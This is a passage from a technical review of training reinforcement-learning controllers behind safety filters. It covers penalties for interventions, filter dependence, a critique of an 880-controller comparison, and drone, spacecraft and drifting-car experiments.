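| Position of the mean | Share of proposals blocked | Average squared correction |
|---|---|---|
| On the boundary | 50% | 0.50σ² |
| One standard deviation inside | 16% | 0.075σ² |
| Two standard deviations inside | 2% | 0.006σ² |

A policy whose mean is exactly the best safe action therefore receives a constant penalty on half its steps. It can avoid most of this penalty by moving its mean away from the boundary, though this may lower its task reward. A proportional penalty shrinks with σ², so a policy with little noise gains less from this move.

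A one-step example shows the trade-off. Let the reward equal the executed action, and let the filter reduce anything above 0.4 to 0.4. The best safe action is then 0.4. With a constant penalty, the mean that earns the most on average is as follows:

| Standard deviation | Penalty per intervention | Best mean | Share of proposals blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 10% |
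| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 2% |

With the larger penalty, the policy stays well inside the safe range and moves closer to the boundary as its noise decreases. With the smaller penalty, the best mean is unsafe. This happens because the filter cuts off noise above 0.4 but not below it, so a higher mean brings the average executed action closer to 0.4. Without any penalty, the policy would always gain by raising its mean.

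A designer must choose a penalty large enough to discourage unsafe proposals but not so large that the controller avoids useful states near the boundary. This avoidance is less of a problem if the exploration noise fades during training. SAC rewards randomness, so its policy may stay further from the boundary than necessary.

### A comparison of stored samples

Krasowski and colleagues compared four ways of recording overrides on a simulated quadrotor that must hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. Three match the first three rows of the table at the start of this section. In the fourth, which they call "both", the algorithm stores two samples, one with the executed action and one with the proposed action and a penalty. Both samples contain the plant's real next state, so neither is imagined.

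One study trained five algorithms with ten random seeds each: TD3, SAC, a deep Q-network (DQN), and PPO with continuous and with discrete actions. One of its two filters replaced a blocked action with a random safe action, and the other executed the safe action closest to the blocked one.

For both filters, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest return and the fewest interventions. It also did better than the average of the unfiltered algorithms. Recording the executed action, alone or as part of "both", helped only with the closest-action filter and lowered returns with the random one.

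When the algorithm recorded the proposed action without a penalty, the random filter did much better than the closest-action filter, probably because random replacements act as a penalty. A random safe action is usually worse than one the policy would have chosen, so training favours policies that propose safe actions themselves. The closest-action filter often replaces an unsafe proposal with a fairly good action, so training does little to discourage unsafe proposals.

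These results average over on-policy and off-policy algorithms, so they do not test the prediction that recording executed actions harms PPO more than SAC. The task also favours penalties because the quadrotor receives the most reward at its hovering point, well inside the safe set, and so loses little by staying away from the boundary. The best routes in Markgraf and colleagues' navigation task pass close to obstacles, which may help explain why penalties made A2C worse there.

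### Starting episodes from recoverable states

Starting states also affect what the algorithm records. A simulator can start an episode in any state, including admissible but unrecoverable ones. Suppose a car starts at a random distance of up to 20 metres from a wall, at a random speed of up to 6 metres per second, and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. In 30 percent of these starting states, it cannot stop in time, so the episode ends in a crash whatever the controller does.

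*Safety Filtering While Training* uses the filter to screen starting states. The simulator draws a state at random, and the filter's solver looks for a plan that leads from there to the safe terminal set. If the solver finds one, the episode begins. Otherwise, the simulator draws another state. This takes about 1.4 draws per episode on average in the car example, and it avoids calculating the whole set of recoverable states. An explicit filter can instead check the starting state's safety margin, and an implicit filter can simulate its backup controller from that state.

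A cautious filter will also reject some recoverable starting states, so the learner gets less practice near the boundary. Safe resets can distort comparisons too. If only the filtered learner starts from recoverable states, its task is easier. Hamilton and colleagues found this problem when they tried to replicate published studies of safe learning methods. Some of those studies also tuned only the safe method's settings, or made only the unfiltered learners continue after unrecoverable failures. When Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

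## What did a comparison of 880 trained controllers find?

Studies of filtered training often change several things at once, so a reader can't tell whether the filter, the penalty or an easier starting position produced the result. Hamilton and colleagues tried to separate these effects in a 2022 study by training 880 controllers and varying one choice at a time. IEEE (2023) published a version in the proceedings of a conference on computing for space missions. The tasks are small and some settings are odd, but Hamilton and colleagues held much more constant than the studies they criticise did.

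They concluded that controllers sometimes come to depend on the filter, that penalties improve training more than filters do, that explicit simplex filters are the best kind to train behind, and that PPO benefits more from filtering than SAC. Their full results, published in 18 tables, support some of these conclusions better than others.

### Faults in earlier comparisons

In his dissertation, Hamilton gives more detail on the unequal comparisons described earlier. In some pendulum experiments, the safe learner started closer to the vertical than the ordinary one. With equal starts, the safe method often learned more slowly. Hamilton cites a 2019 paper by Cheng and colleagues as an example of the claims he doubts. It reported "much greater sample efficiency" based on two algorithms and two tasks. He does not say which faults apply to that paper.

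Many studies also reported only one training run. Reinforcement learning depends heavily on random numbers, so one run may be lucky, and researchers who do several can publish only the best. Hamilton cites earlier work that recommends using at least five random seeds.

### How the study worked

The three tasks were the pendulum, 2D spacecraft docking and 3D spacecraft docking. The pendulum had only an implicit simplex filter, while both docking tasks had all four filter types. Hamilton and colleagues compared five ways of training. Two used no filter. The *baseline* had no safety penalty, and the *baseline with penalty* had a deduction for breaking a safety rule. The other three used the first three recording options from the previous section, which record the proposed action (*filter*), the proposed action with an intervention penalty (*filter with penalty*) and the executed action (*corrected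 action*).

The pendulum experiments did not include the baseline with penalty. Counting both algorithms, there were 88 combinations, each trained with ten seeds, for a total of 880 controllers. All five ways of training used the same starting states and algorithm settings. Each trained controller then made 100 test runs with the filter on and 100 with it off, so every average below covers 1,000 runs across ten seeds.

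### What the docking scores measure

A controller earns 1 point for docking and loses 1 for crashing, drifting more than 200 metres away or running out of time. It also earns 0.0125 points for each metre it gets closer. A clean docking from the starting range of 100 to 150 metres is worth between 2.0 and 2.6 points.

The test scores also include two safety deductions: 0.001 points for each intervention, and 0.1 points plus a tenth of the excess speed in metres per second for each step above the speed limit. Controllers trained without penalties never encountered these deductions in training, so their test returns can be very low even when they dock. Conversely, a controller can have a high success rate despite speeding on the way to the target, because the success rate doesn't account for speeding.

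The results for PPO controllers trained in 2D docking with the explicit simplex filter show both problems. All of these tests took place with the filter off.

| Training | Success rate | Steps over the speed limit | Episode length (steps) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.47 | 132 | 261 | −19.6 |
| Baseline with penalty | 0.68 | 1.1 | 759 | 1.7 |
| Filter | 0.83 | 155 | 230 | −18.3 |
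| Filter with penalty | 0.89 | 1.2 | 703 | 2.1 |
| Corrected action | 0 | 18 | 18 | −22.7 |

Controllers trained behind the filter without a penalty succeeded nearly as often as those trained with one, but broke the speed limit on about two-thirds of their steps. Their episodes lasted 230 seconds on average, while a spacecraft starting 125 metres away and flying exactly at the limit needs about 310 seconds to reach the docking zone. The two penalised groups took more than twice as long as the limit required. The reward gave them little incentive to go faster, because it subtracts nothing for time taken before the 1,000-step cutoff.

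### Penalties and filters compared

Hamilton and colleagues rank the baseline with penalty first and recommend the filter with penalty when training itself has to be safe. They judged each configuration by how well its controllers performed without the filter, and used learning speed to break ties.

The table above does not match that ranking, since it shows the filter with penalty doing better on both success and return. Across the eight docking comparisons for PPO, the filter with penalty had the higher success rate in six and the higher return in three. The two measures give different results because some controllers trained this way docked often but broke the speed limit on the way.

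An accident of the design shows how much of this could be chance. The two baselines never use a filter in training, yet Hamilton and colleagues trained a new set for each filter type. Tested without a filter, the four sets for each task should perform alike:

| PPO training | 2D success rates | 3D success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.47, 0.37, 0.27, 0.20 | 0.23, 0.28, 0.27, 0.26 |
| Baseline with penalty | 0.68, 0.69, 0.93, 0.76 | 0.89, 0.89, 0.79, 0.80 |

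In 2D, the same method's results ranged from 0.68 to 0.93. Sampling error over the 1,000 test runs is below 2 percentage points, so this variation must come from training. The range is also wider than the gap between 0.68 and 0.89 in the explicit simplex results. Hamilton lists the same ten seeds for every experiment, so it is unclear why the sets differ. Even averages over ten controllers are evidently too noisy here to rank two methods that perform similarly.

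The effect of the penalty itself is clear despite this noise. Averaged over the four sets, adding a speed penalty to the baseline raised the success rate from 0.33 to 0.76 in 2D and from 0.26 to 0.84 in 3D. Without a penalty, the four filter types gave success rates of 0.83, 0.23, 0.34 and 0.19 in 2D, and no more than 0.55 in 3D. These results support Hamilton and colleagues' conclusion that a good reward function matters more than safe exploration. The exception is the explicit simplex filter in 2D, which had a higher success rate alone than the penalty alone, but with far more speeding.

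The docking task may exaggerate this advantage because its safety rule closely matches what a controller must do to succeed. A spacecraft must enter the docking zone at less than 0.2 metres per second, and the speed limit there is 0.24. A controller that breaks the limit near the target is about to crash. The speed penalty provides feedback about this at every step, whereas the deduction for the crash comes only once, at the end. A penalty would help less with a task whose safety rule conflicts with its goal.

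Separating the penalty from the filter is useful because other studies often remove both together. *Learning When to Act* (2026) removed both on pendulum, cart-pole and quadrotor tasks and got worse results on all three, but that test cannot show how much each part contributed.

The ranking also changes if the filter stays on during testing. In 2D docking, controllers trained without a filter or penalty then succeeded in 49% to 73% of their tests, while those trained behind the filter succeeded in 85% to 96%. The unpenalised filter group had the highest success rate of the five groups with three of the four filter types. In 3D, training behind the filter helped with three of the four types, but the penalised group did better still. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues trained a PPO policy without a filter and then ran it with one, its return fell, which they attribute to the policy not having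 adapted to the filter.

### Evidence of dependence

Hamilton and colleagues call a controller dependent if it needs the filter to behave safely and successfully. They test for this by switching the filter off and checking whether the return and success rate fall sharply. They find that controllers sometimes become dependent.

The table gives the success rates of PPO controllers trained behind each filter. The last column shows how often the penalised controllers broke the speed limit with the filter off.

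| Task and filter | No penalty: on | No penalty: off | With penalty: on | With penalty: off | Steps over limit, with penalty, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit simplex | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 2D, explicit ASIF | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 153 |
| 2D, implicit simplex | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 148 |
| 2D, implicit ASIF | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 156 |
| 3D, explicit simplex | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1 |
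| 3D, explicit ASIF | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 6 |
| 3D, implicit simplex | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 3D, implicit ASIF | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 78 |

With the implicit simplex filter, the success rate of controllers trained without a penalty in 2D fell from 0.92 to 0.34, while the success rate of those trained with a penalty in 3D did not fall. In the pendulum task, PPO controllers trained on proposed actions did equally well with and without the filter. Hamilton explains that the pendulum's best behaviour lies well inside its safety limits, whereas a docking controller regularly reaches the boundary of its limits.

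The penalty reduced the loss of success in all three 2D cases where that loss was large without it, but the resulting controllers were not always safe. Penalised controllers trained with either 2D ASIF docked in more than three-quarters of their unfiltered tests, but broke the speed limit on about 150 steps per run.

A drop in performance when the filter is switched off does not prove that training with the filter caused it. In the 2D tests with the implicit simplex filter, the baseline controllers, which had trained without a filter, also did worse without it. Their success rate fell from 0.73 to 0.27 and their return from 1.7 to −22.1. They could not have learned to rely on a filter; the filter was compensating for their poor control. Hamilton and colleagues say that only controllers trained with a filter can become dependent on it, but by their test, these baseline controllers would also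 count as dependent.

A fairer comparison has both groups fly without the filter. The filter-trained controllers then reached 0.34 and the baseline controllers 0.27. Controllers trained behind the two ASIFs in 2D scored 0.23 and 0.19, within or just below the range of the four baseline sets. Training behind these filters did not clearly make controllers worse at flying alone, but it did not teach them what the filter was doing for them.

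Hamilton and colleagues also say that whether a controller becomes dependent is random and varies with the seed. They cite the larger standard deviations in the tests without the filter. For the success rate, a larger standard deviation doesn't support the claim, because the standard deviation of an outcome that is either 0 or 1 follows from its mean. If the success rate is 0.34, the standard deviation is 0.47 whether all ten controllers succeed about a third of the time or a few always succeed and the rest never do. The claim may still be right, but testing it requires results for individual controllers.

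They found dependence more often with PPO than with SAC. The docking returns do not clearly support this. In 2D docking, the return of SAC controllers trained with a filter but no penalty fell by 38 to 50 points when the filter was turned off, whatever the filter type. PPO controllers showed such a drop only with the implicit simplex filter. SAC's success rate could hardly fall because it was already close to zero.

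### What the penalty actually penalised

Penalised controllers sometimes learned to avoid interventions almost entirely, which is surprising because the penalty is only 0.001 points per intervention. The test returns suggest an explanation that Hamilton and colleagues do not discuss.

Without speeding deductions, a docking return cannot fall much below −3.3. The worst case is a controller that drifts from 100 to 200 metres away (−1.25), leaves the area (−1) and triggers the filter on all 1,000 steps (−1). But the unpenalised PPO controllers averaged −22.5 in 2D with the explicit simplex filter on, so the reward function must have deducted points for speeding while the filter was active.

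The controllers averaged 242 interventions per run, and the missing points amount to about 0.1 per intervention. This would happen if the filter held the spacecraft at the speed limit and the reward function counted it as slightly over. *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) reports some minor violations during training even with a working filter, and attributes them to conflicting constraints. In 3D, however, the deductions are too large for small violations to explain them all.

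The next table compares these returns with the effect of the penalty. It leaves out the implicit ASIF in 3D, which overrode every action.

| Task and filter | PPO: return with filter on, no penalty | PPO: interventions without → with penalty | SAC: return with filter on, no penalty | SAC: interventions without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit simplex | −22.5 | 242 → 1 | −14.6 | 148 → 25 |
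| 2D, explicit ASIF | −18.8 | 288 → 199 | −0.1 | 257 → 265 |
| 2D, implicit simplex | 2.0 | 137 → 108 | 0.5 | 46 → 43 |
| 2D, implicit ASIF | −17.5 | 290 → 205 | 0.0 | 337 → 323 |
| 3D, explicit simplex | −24.5 | 149 → 0 | −56.3 | 113 → 2 |
| 3D, explicit ASIF | −35.8 | 296 → 65 | −14.5 | 252 → 156 |
| 3D, implicit simplex | −33.3 | 153 → 0 | −56.7 | 82 → 0 |

With both algorithms, the penalty made little difference to the number of interventions when the filter prevented deductions for speeding. When the filter did not prevent them, the penalty reduced interventions, often to almost none.

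One likely reason is that the penalised controllers also lost reward for speeding during training, 100 times as much as for an intervention. Hamilton and colleagues say that the filter configurations cannot use a speeding penalty because the filter allows no violations. But their reward table lists both deductions under the penalty configurations, and the returns show that the speeding deduction applied in tests with the filter on. If it also applied in training, part of their evidence that penalising interventions prevents dependence on the filter is instead evidence about penalising speeding.

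This would explain the 2D results with the implicit simplex filter, where the penalty failed to prevent dependence. That filter kept the spacecraft within the limit, so the controllers would have lost only the 0.001. It would also explain the results with the two ASIFs in 2D. With the filter on, the penalised PPO controllers trained behind these ASIFs raised their return to about 2, so they were no longer losing reward for speeding, but they still triggered about 200 interventions per run. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

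### Which filter type to train behind

Hamilton and colleagues recommend the explicit simplex filter because the penalised PPO controllers trained with it performed consistently well and did not depend on it. Their results support this for the experiments they ran. It was the only filter type whose penalised controllers docked reliably and kept to the speed limit in both 2D and 3D, with success rates of 0.89 and 0.93 without the filter.

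In the plots of training progress, controllers behind ASIFs began to dock earlier, but those behind simplex filters reached a higher return sooner. In the final results, the implicit simplex filter had the lowest success rate of the four filters in 2D, at 0.46, but reached 0.92 in 3D. The best and worst of the three working filters in 3D differed by 0.04, which is less than the differences between repeated baselines.

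The fourth filter in 3D, the implicit ASIF, did not work usefully. It intervened on every step, even when the controllers from the baseline with penalty were flying. Without the filter, these controllers had a success rate of 0.80 and exceeded the speed limit about once per run, but with it they docked in only 0.03 of their tests. The three groups of PPO controllers trained behind this filter have the same average return to four decimal places, −10.4772, because the filter's output did not depend on the actions they proposed. The failure is better evidence about this one filter, which may have had a fault or a badly chosen setting, than about implicit filters in general, though Hamilton and colleagues count it against them.

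The 2D ASIFs also intervened when there was little need. Controllers from the baseline with penalty triggered the explicit simplex filter about once per run and the explicit ASIF 135 times per run. An ASIF slows the spacecraft before it reaches the limit, so penalizing interventions also penalizes flight within the limit. Each task used only one version of each filter type, with one set of constants, so a less cautious ASIF might have produced different results.

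### PPO and SAC

According to Hamilton and colleagues, PPO benefits more than SAC from a filter because PPO mostly repeats what has worked, so guiding it towards safe behaviour helps it learn that behaviour. SAC relies more on exploration, which the filter restricts.

The docking experiments cannot test this, because SAC hardly ever docked. Its best group, a baseline group, succeeded in 4% of tests without the filter and 11% with it, so the filter did not cause the failure. Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that the environments' designers had chosen the rewards with PPO in mind.

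SAC's bonus for randomness probably made this worse. The bonus is the entropy of the policy's action distribution times a coefficient, which Hamilton gives as 0.2. Uniformly random thrust between −1 and 1 in two directions has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39, so it earns a bonus of 0.28 on every step. Approaching the target at 0.4 metres per second earns 0.005. Four steps of random thrust earn more than the one point for docking, and docking also ends the episode, which stops the bonus. Consistent with this, the SAC controllers from the baseline with penalty lasted at least 974 of 1,000 steps on average, kept mostly within the speed limit and almost never docked.

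According to the printed settings, SAC's critic ends in a rectified linear unit, which cannot output a negative number. If they are accurate, the critic could not represent the expected return of any state where penalties outweighed rewards. This would not matter in the pendulum task, where nearly every reward is positive.

SAC did learn to balance the pendulum, so this task offers the only fair comparison:

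| Training | PPO: return with filter on | PPO: return with filter off | SAC: return with filter on | SAC: return with filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 988.0 | 987.3 | 983.1 | 982.9 |
| Filter | 987.8 | 987.6 | 983.9 | 982.8 |
| Filter with penalty | 987.6 | 987.8 | 984.1 | 984.1 |
| Corrected action | 850.7 | 306.8 | 984.6 | 984.5 |

Apart from PPO with corrected actions, every group finished within a few points of the others, and the filter rarely intervened. The only safety failure among these groups was one fall in 1,000 runs, by an SAC controller trained behind the filter and tested without it. Filtering did not improve PPO's final scores, so any benefit must come from faster learning, which Hamilton and colleagues show in their training curves.

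The PPO pendulum runs had a discount factor of zero, so the algorithm counted only the reward for the current step and ignored the rewards lost when a fall ended an episode early. This works because the pendulum's reward favours safe behaviour at each step. According to the equations of motion, a controller that always picks the torque with the highest immediate reward returns the pendulum slowly towards the vertical, never lets it lean beyond about 0.82 radians and earns about 988 points per episode. The successful PPO groups earned between 987 and 988. Because the task did not require planning ahead, their independence from the filter is weak evidence about tasks where safety depends on foresight.

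The study's clearest results came from training on corrected actions. PPO's average return fell from 851 with the filter to 307 without it, and the average unfiltered run ended in a fall after 65 of 200 steps. SAC, however, had its highest return when trained on corrected actions. This difference is expected, because executed actions bias PPO's updates but not SAC's.

In docking, controllers trained with PPO on corrected actions had a success rate of zero without the filter in all eight comparisons. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that constant interventions near the boundary kept these controllers from exploring other options. Biased updates seem a likelier explanation, given the size of the corrections. With the explicit simplex filter in 2D, the average correction was 12.8. Thrust is supposed to stay between −1 and 1 in each direction, so no correction should exceed about 2.8. The policy's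 proposed actions had drifted far outside the permitted range. The filter replaced all of them there, and PPO could not reliably learn from the recorded data to bring them back into range.

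## Do the results hold on harder tasks and on real machines?

Hamilton and colleagues trained and tested their controllers entirely in simulation, on tasks with at most six state variables. Other researchers have since worked with drones, walking robots, a drifting car and a spacecraft that has to manage its temperature and battery. Some tested the trained controllers on real machines. Their results are hard to compare because each group chose its own filter, baseline and measure of success.

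### Drones on a figure-eight course

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Federico Pizarro Bejarano, Lukas Brunke and Angela Schoellig used PPO to train controllers for the Crazyflie 2.0, a small drone with four rotors. The simulated drone has 12 state variables, and the controller sets the thrust of each rotor 50 times a second. The controller earns up to 1 point per step for keeping the drone close to a target that flies a figure-eight in 5 seconds, so a perfect flight earns 250 points. The drone must also stay inside a region 5 percent smaller than the course, so it can't follow the target all the way without leaving that region.

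This conflict encourages chattering, because the controller keeps trying to follow the target across the boundary and the filter keeps correcting it. To measure this, Bejarano and colleagues used the size of the changes between successive actions:

√( Σ ‖(u_k − u_(k−1))/δt‖² ),

where u_k is the executed action at step k and δt is the length of a step. A lower value means smoother control.

Their predictive filter plans 20 steps (0.4 seconds) ahead and allows for a limited error in its model of the drone. During training it minimised only the correction to the current action. In the tests it minimised the combined corrections to the current and next actions, which reduced chattering for every controller.

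They made three changes to ordinary training: filtering the actions, penalising the squared correction, and starting episodes only from recoverable states. They trained controllers with every combination of these changes, using five random seeds per combination, and tested them all with the filter on from the same 100 starting states, so differences in the test results come from training.

Filtering the actions cut violations during training to almost none, especially when episodes also started from recoverable states. The penalty also reduced violations, made the controllers smoother and raised their returns. Safe starting states clearly sped up learning and improved the test results. Combining all three gave the highest return, the fastest learning and the fewest violations, although two other combinations gave smoother control.

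Controllers trained with filtering and safe starting states reached 80 percent of their final return ten times faster than ordinary PPO. Ordinary PPO needed 2.5 times as many steps to pass a return of 200, so their lead was largest early in training. Safe starting states alone also sped up learning, so the improvement was not entirely due to the filter.

Ordinary PPO had no penalty for breaking the rules in that comparison, so Bejarano and colleagues ran a second one in which the unfiltered learner received a fixed penalty for each step in violation. The filtered learner had all three changes and a penalty proportional to the filter's squared correction.

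| Training | Penalty weight | Return in tests | Rate of change of actions | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0 | 200.2 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| Unfiltered | 0.01 | 208.3 | 10.0 | 78.0% |
| Unfiltered | 0.1 | 210.3 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1 | 199.1 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| Filtered | 0.1 | 212.6 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Filtered | 1 | 214.1 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filtered | 10 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
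| Filtered | 100 | 202.4 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

The best filtered controllers scored 7 percent more than the unpenalised baseline but only 2 percent more than the best penalised one. The standard deviations are about 14 points, so the smaller difference is weak evidence of an advantage. The penalties also explain most of the improvement in smoothness. Larger penalties reduced chattering with either kind of training, and the filtered controllers with the highest return chattered more than the best penalised baseline.

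The advantage in learning speed also shrank. The penalised baselines needed 1.8 times as many steps as the fastest filtered learner to pass 200. But each of the filtered learner's steps took about five times as long to compute, so it needed nearly three times as much computing time in this simulator.

The clearest difference is in safety during training. Despite penalties, the unfiltered learner violated the constraints on at least two-thirds of its steps, compared with about one in 450 for the filtered learner. The filtered learner's violations occurred because Bejarano and colleagues had softened the filter's constraints so that the solver would always find an answer. The filtered tests had no violations.

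### Flying the controllers on a real drone

For the real flights, Bejarano and colleagues trained new controllers in a simulator that included the Crazyflie's internal software. They randomly varied the simulated physics and added noise so the controllers would cope with differences between the simulator and the real drone. The task was also simpler, because the drone flew a flat figure-eight and the controller chose only its roll and pitch angles. The table shows averages over five flights per setting, all with the filter on. A perfect flight would earn 375 points.

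| Training | Penalty weight | Return in flight | Rate of change of actions | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0 | 263.5 | 237.3 | 47.7% |
| Unfiltered | 1 | 311.7 | 143.8 | 14.3% |
| Filtered | 0.1 | 314.2 | 234.8 | 11.9% |
| Filtered | 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 | 6.3% |
| Filtered | 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 | 2.7% |

The main pattern also held on hardware. Filtered training improved the return by 20 percent over the unpenalised baseline and by just over 1 percent over the penalised one. Bejarano and colleagues report that their approach raised the return by up to 1.5 percent over the penalised baseline and made the actions 7 percent less smooth, but these figures come from different controllers. The controller with the 1.5 percent gain changed its actions 39 percent more sharply than the baseline, and the one that was 7 percent less smooth had a lower return.

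The filter also prevented fewer violations in this training. With the smallest penalty, the filtered learner violated the constraints on 11.9 percent of its steps, not far below the rate for the penalised baseline. The random physics and noise made the filter's predictions less accurate. Bejarano and colleagues set the filter's error limit at 0.05, the average prediction error plus three standard deviations, although the largest error they had measured was 0.13. A limit of 0.13 would have covered every measured error but made the filter more cautious.

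They suggest that the gain over the unpenalised baseline was larger on the real drone because the filter there was already more cautious. A more cautious filter changes more of the controller's actions, so a controller trained without it ends up further from the conditions it was trained in.

### A spacecraft with thirteen limits

*Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* covers a task with many more safety rules. Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues simulated a 12-kilogram spacecraft that inspects another one in orbit. Its six degrees of freedom are movement along three axes and rotation about three. Its camera inspects 100 points on a sphere around the target, and a point counts only if the Sun is shining on it. Some points have more weight than others, and the task is complete when the inspected points add up to 95 percent of the total weight.

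The filter enforces thirteen inequalities at once. The spacecraft must

- avoid a collision, stay within 800 metres and slow down as it approaches;
- stay on a path that would not lead to a collision in the next 500 seconds if its thrusters failed;
- limit its speed along each axis and its rotation about each axis;
- keep its camera at least 40 degrees away from the Sun;
- keep one side below 10 °C and its battery above 1 kilojoule.

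The battery and camera rules can conflict because the solar panels face the same way as the camera. Charging the battery requires turning towards the Sun, while protecting the camera requires turning away. The battery starts with 5 to 7 kilojoules and drains at 15 watts. Without charging, it would reach its minimum allowed charge in less than seven minutes, and an inspection takes about fifty minutes.

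Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues put all the rules into one ASIF. For several of them, as for the car's distance from the wall in the braking example, the action does not directly affect the margin's rate of change. For the camera, the margin h is the angle to the Sun minus 40 degrees. A torque changes how fast the rotation speeds up, so it has no immediate effect on ḣ. A high-order control barrier function solves this by adding a second margin,

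ψ = ḣ + α₁h,

and apply the barrier condition to it:

ψ̇ + α₂ψ ≥ 0.

The torque does affect ψ̇. As long as ψ stays non-negative, ḣ ≥ −α₁h, which is the original barrier condition. Temperature is one step further from the torque, because torque changes the rotation, which changes the angle to the Sun, which changes the heating. The researchers avoided adding a third margin by making the temperature limit slightly stricter when the monitored side faces the Sun or the Earth. This puts the angles in the margin itself, so two steps are enough.

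With so many rules, there may be no action that satisfies them all. The filter therefore solves

minimise ‖u − u_NN‖² + Σ w_i δ_i²,

subject to ḣ_i + α_i(h_i) ≥ δ_i for every rule i,

where α_i(h_i) is the allowance that grows with the margin. A negative slack variable δ_i relaxes a rule, but the weight w_i of 10¹² makes this so expensive that the solver does it only when rules conflict. The collision rule has no slack.

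### Running the filter faster than the learner

The network chooses an action every 10 seconds, while the filter checks and corrects it every second. Choosing less often means the network makes about 300 decisions in a 50-minute inspection instead of 3,000, and each decision has a more noticeable effect. The filter runs more often because the barrier condition assumes continuous correction. One thruster can change the spacecraft's speed by only about 0.08 metres per second in one second, but in 10 seconds it can change it by more than 0.8, which is close to the speed limit at 100 metres from the target.

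Between the network's decisions, the filter treats its own previous output as the proposed action. If it reduces the thrust in one second, it starts from the reduced thrust in the next, even if the network's original proposal would by then be safe. A correction can therefore last several seconds longer than it is needed. The filter discards its previous output when the network makes its next decision, so the learner still faces a Markov decision process. Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues give no results for a filter running at the learner's rate, so the size of the benefit from running it faster is unknown.

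### Faster learning, higher fuel use

They trained PPO controllers with and without the filter for 5 million steps, using ten seeds each. The filtered controllers inspected almost all the points from the start of training, while the unfiltered ones inspected very few. Without the filter, early episodes ended quickly because the spacecraft crashed, flew away or ran out of power. The filter prevented this, and some of its rules also helped directly with the task. For example, keeping the camera pointed away from the Sun makes it more likely to see the sunlit side of the target.

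Both groups completed the inspection by the end of training. The researchers then tested the controller from each seed on the same 100 cases, and turned the filter on only for controllers that had trained with it.

| Measure | Trained and tested without filter | Trained and tested with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted share of points inspected | 0.955 | 0.957 |
| Time (seconds) | 3,031 | 3,264 |
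| Fuel use (metres per second of speed change) | 10.9 | 15.9 |
| Torque (newton metres) | 0.019 | 0.061 |
| Total reward | 2.15 | 2.02 |
| Steps with any violation | 4.7% | 0.2% |

The filtered controllers used 46 percent more fuel and three times as much torque. Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues attribute this to avoiding unsafe states, but the table can't confirm that, because it compares controllers that follow the rules with controllers that don't. Most of the unfiltered controllers' violations were speeding, which the reward function did not penalise. Training the baseline with a speed penalty, or flying the unfiltered controllers behind the filter, would have shown how much of the extra fuel was unavoidable. The filtered learner also received no penalty for interventions, so it had little reason to brake by itself if the filter would do it.

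In a few runs, the filtered controllers must have been more than about 620 metres from the target, although every run started within 100 metres. They sometimes exceeded 5 metres per second along an axis, which the unfiltered controllers never did. Yet they almost never broke the distance-dependent speed limit, which is stricter than 5 metres per second at distances below about 620 metres. The fuel and time averages use only the middle half of the results, so they would not reveal such runs.

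### From simulated inspection to laboratory flights

Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues trained 20 inspection networks with PPO, all without a filter, and chose four for quadrotor flights. The flights therefore test how a filter and a network behave on hardware, but not whether training with a filter helps.

In most flights, 1 metre in the laboratory represented 65 metres in space. In the "open-loop" flights, the network and filter worked from a perfect simulated state, and the quadrotor followed the resulting path. In the "closed-loop" flights, the network and filter used the quadrotor's measured position and speed.

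One open-loop comparison shows how a filter affects a controller that has never trained with it. The unfiltered network circled the target and inspected nearly every point. With the filter on, frequent speed corrections pulled it into a slightly tighter orbit, and it missed some points but used 10 metres per second less fuel. In the six-degree-of-freedom study, filtering was associated with higher fuel use, so the effect on fuel depends on how the unfiltered controller flies.

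Real measurements caused more trouble in the closed-loop flights, where the network reacted to every small error in the measured state and its thrust chattered even with the filter off. The drone also drifted off course towards the laboratory wall, until a separate filter designed for quadrotors turned it away. The network made decisions at least 25 times as often as in training, which may have contributed, but the researchers did not test this.

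They also tested the spacecraft filter with a controller that deliberately steered into the target. In the open-loop flight, the filter kept the simulated spacecraft 10 metres away as intended, but the quadrotor crossed the boundary because the filter did not receive the quadrotor's real position. In the closed-loop flight, both the simulated and the measured positions crossed the boundary. The spacecraft then stayed close to the boundary instead of continuing to the target, because the barrier condition ḣ ≥ −αh requires the margin h to grow once it is negative. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues suggest a filter that accounts for disturbances, like the one on the Crazyflie.

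### A drifting car

A drifting driver makes the rear tyres slide so that the car travels partly sideways through a turn. Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter*, trained a network to plan such drifts in a vehicle simulator, starting at 60 kilometres per hour. The network proposes how tightly the car should turn and estimates the friction of the road, and a conventional controller works out the steering and driving force. The filter corrects only the proposed curvature. It predicts 10 steps ahead and is designed to keep the car within 1.5 metres of its path.

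The planner trained with DDPG for up to 3,000 episodes. It improved faster and reached higher rewards with the filter than without it. In an 18-second test drift, the filtered planner's average sideways error was 26 percent smaller than the unfiltered planner's, and its average heading error was 42 percent smaller. The car's speed and slip angle were about equally accurate with both planners.

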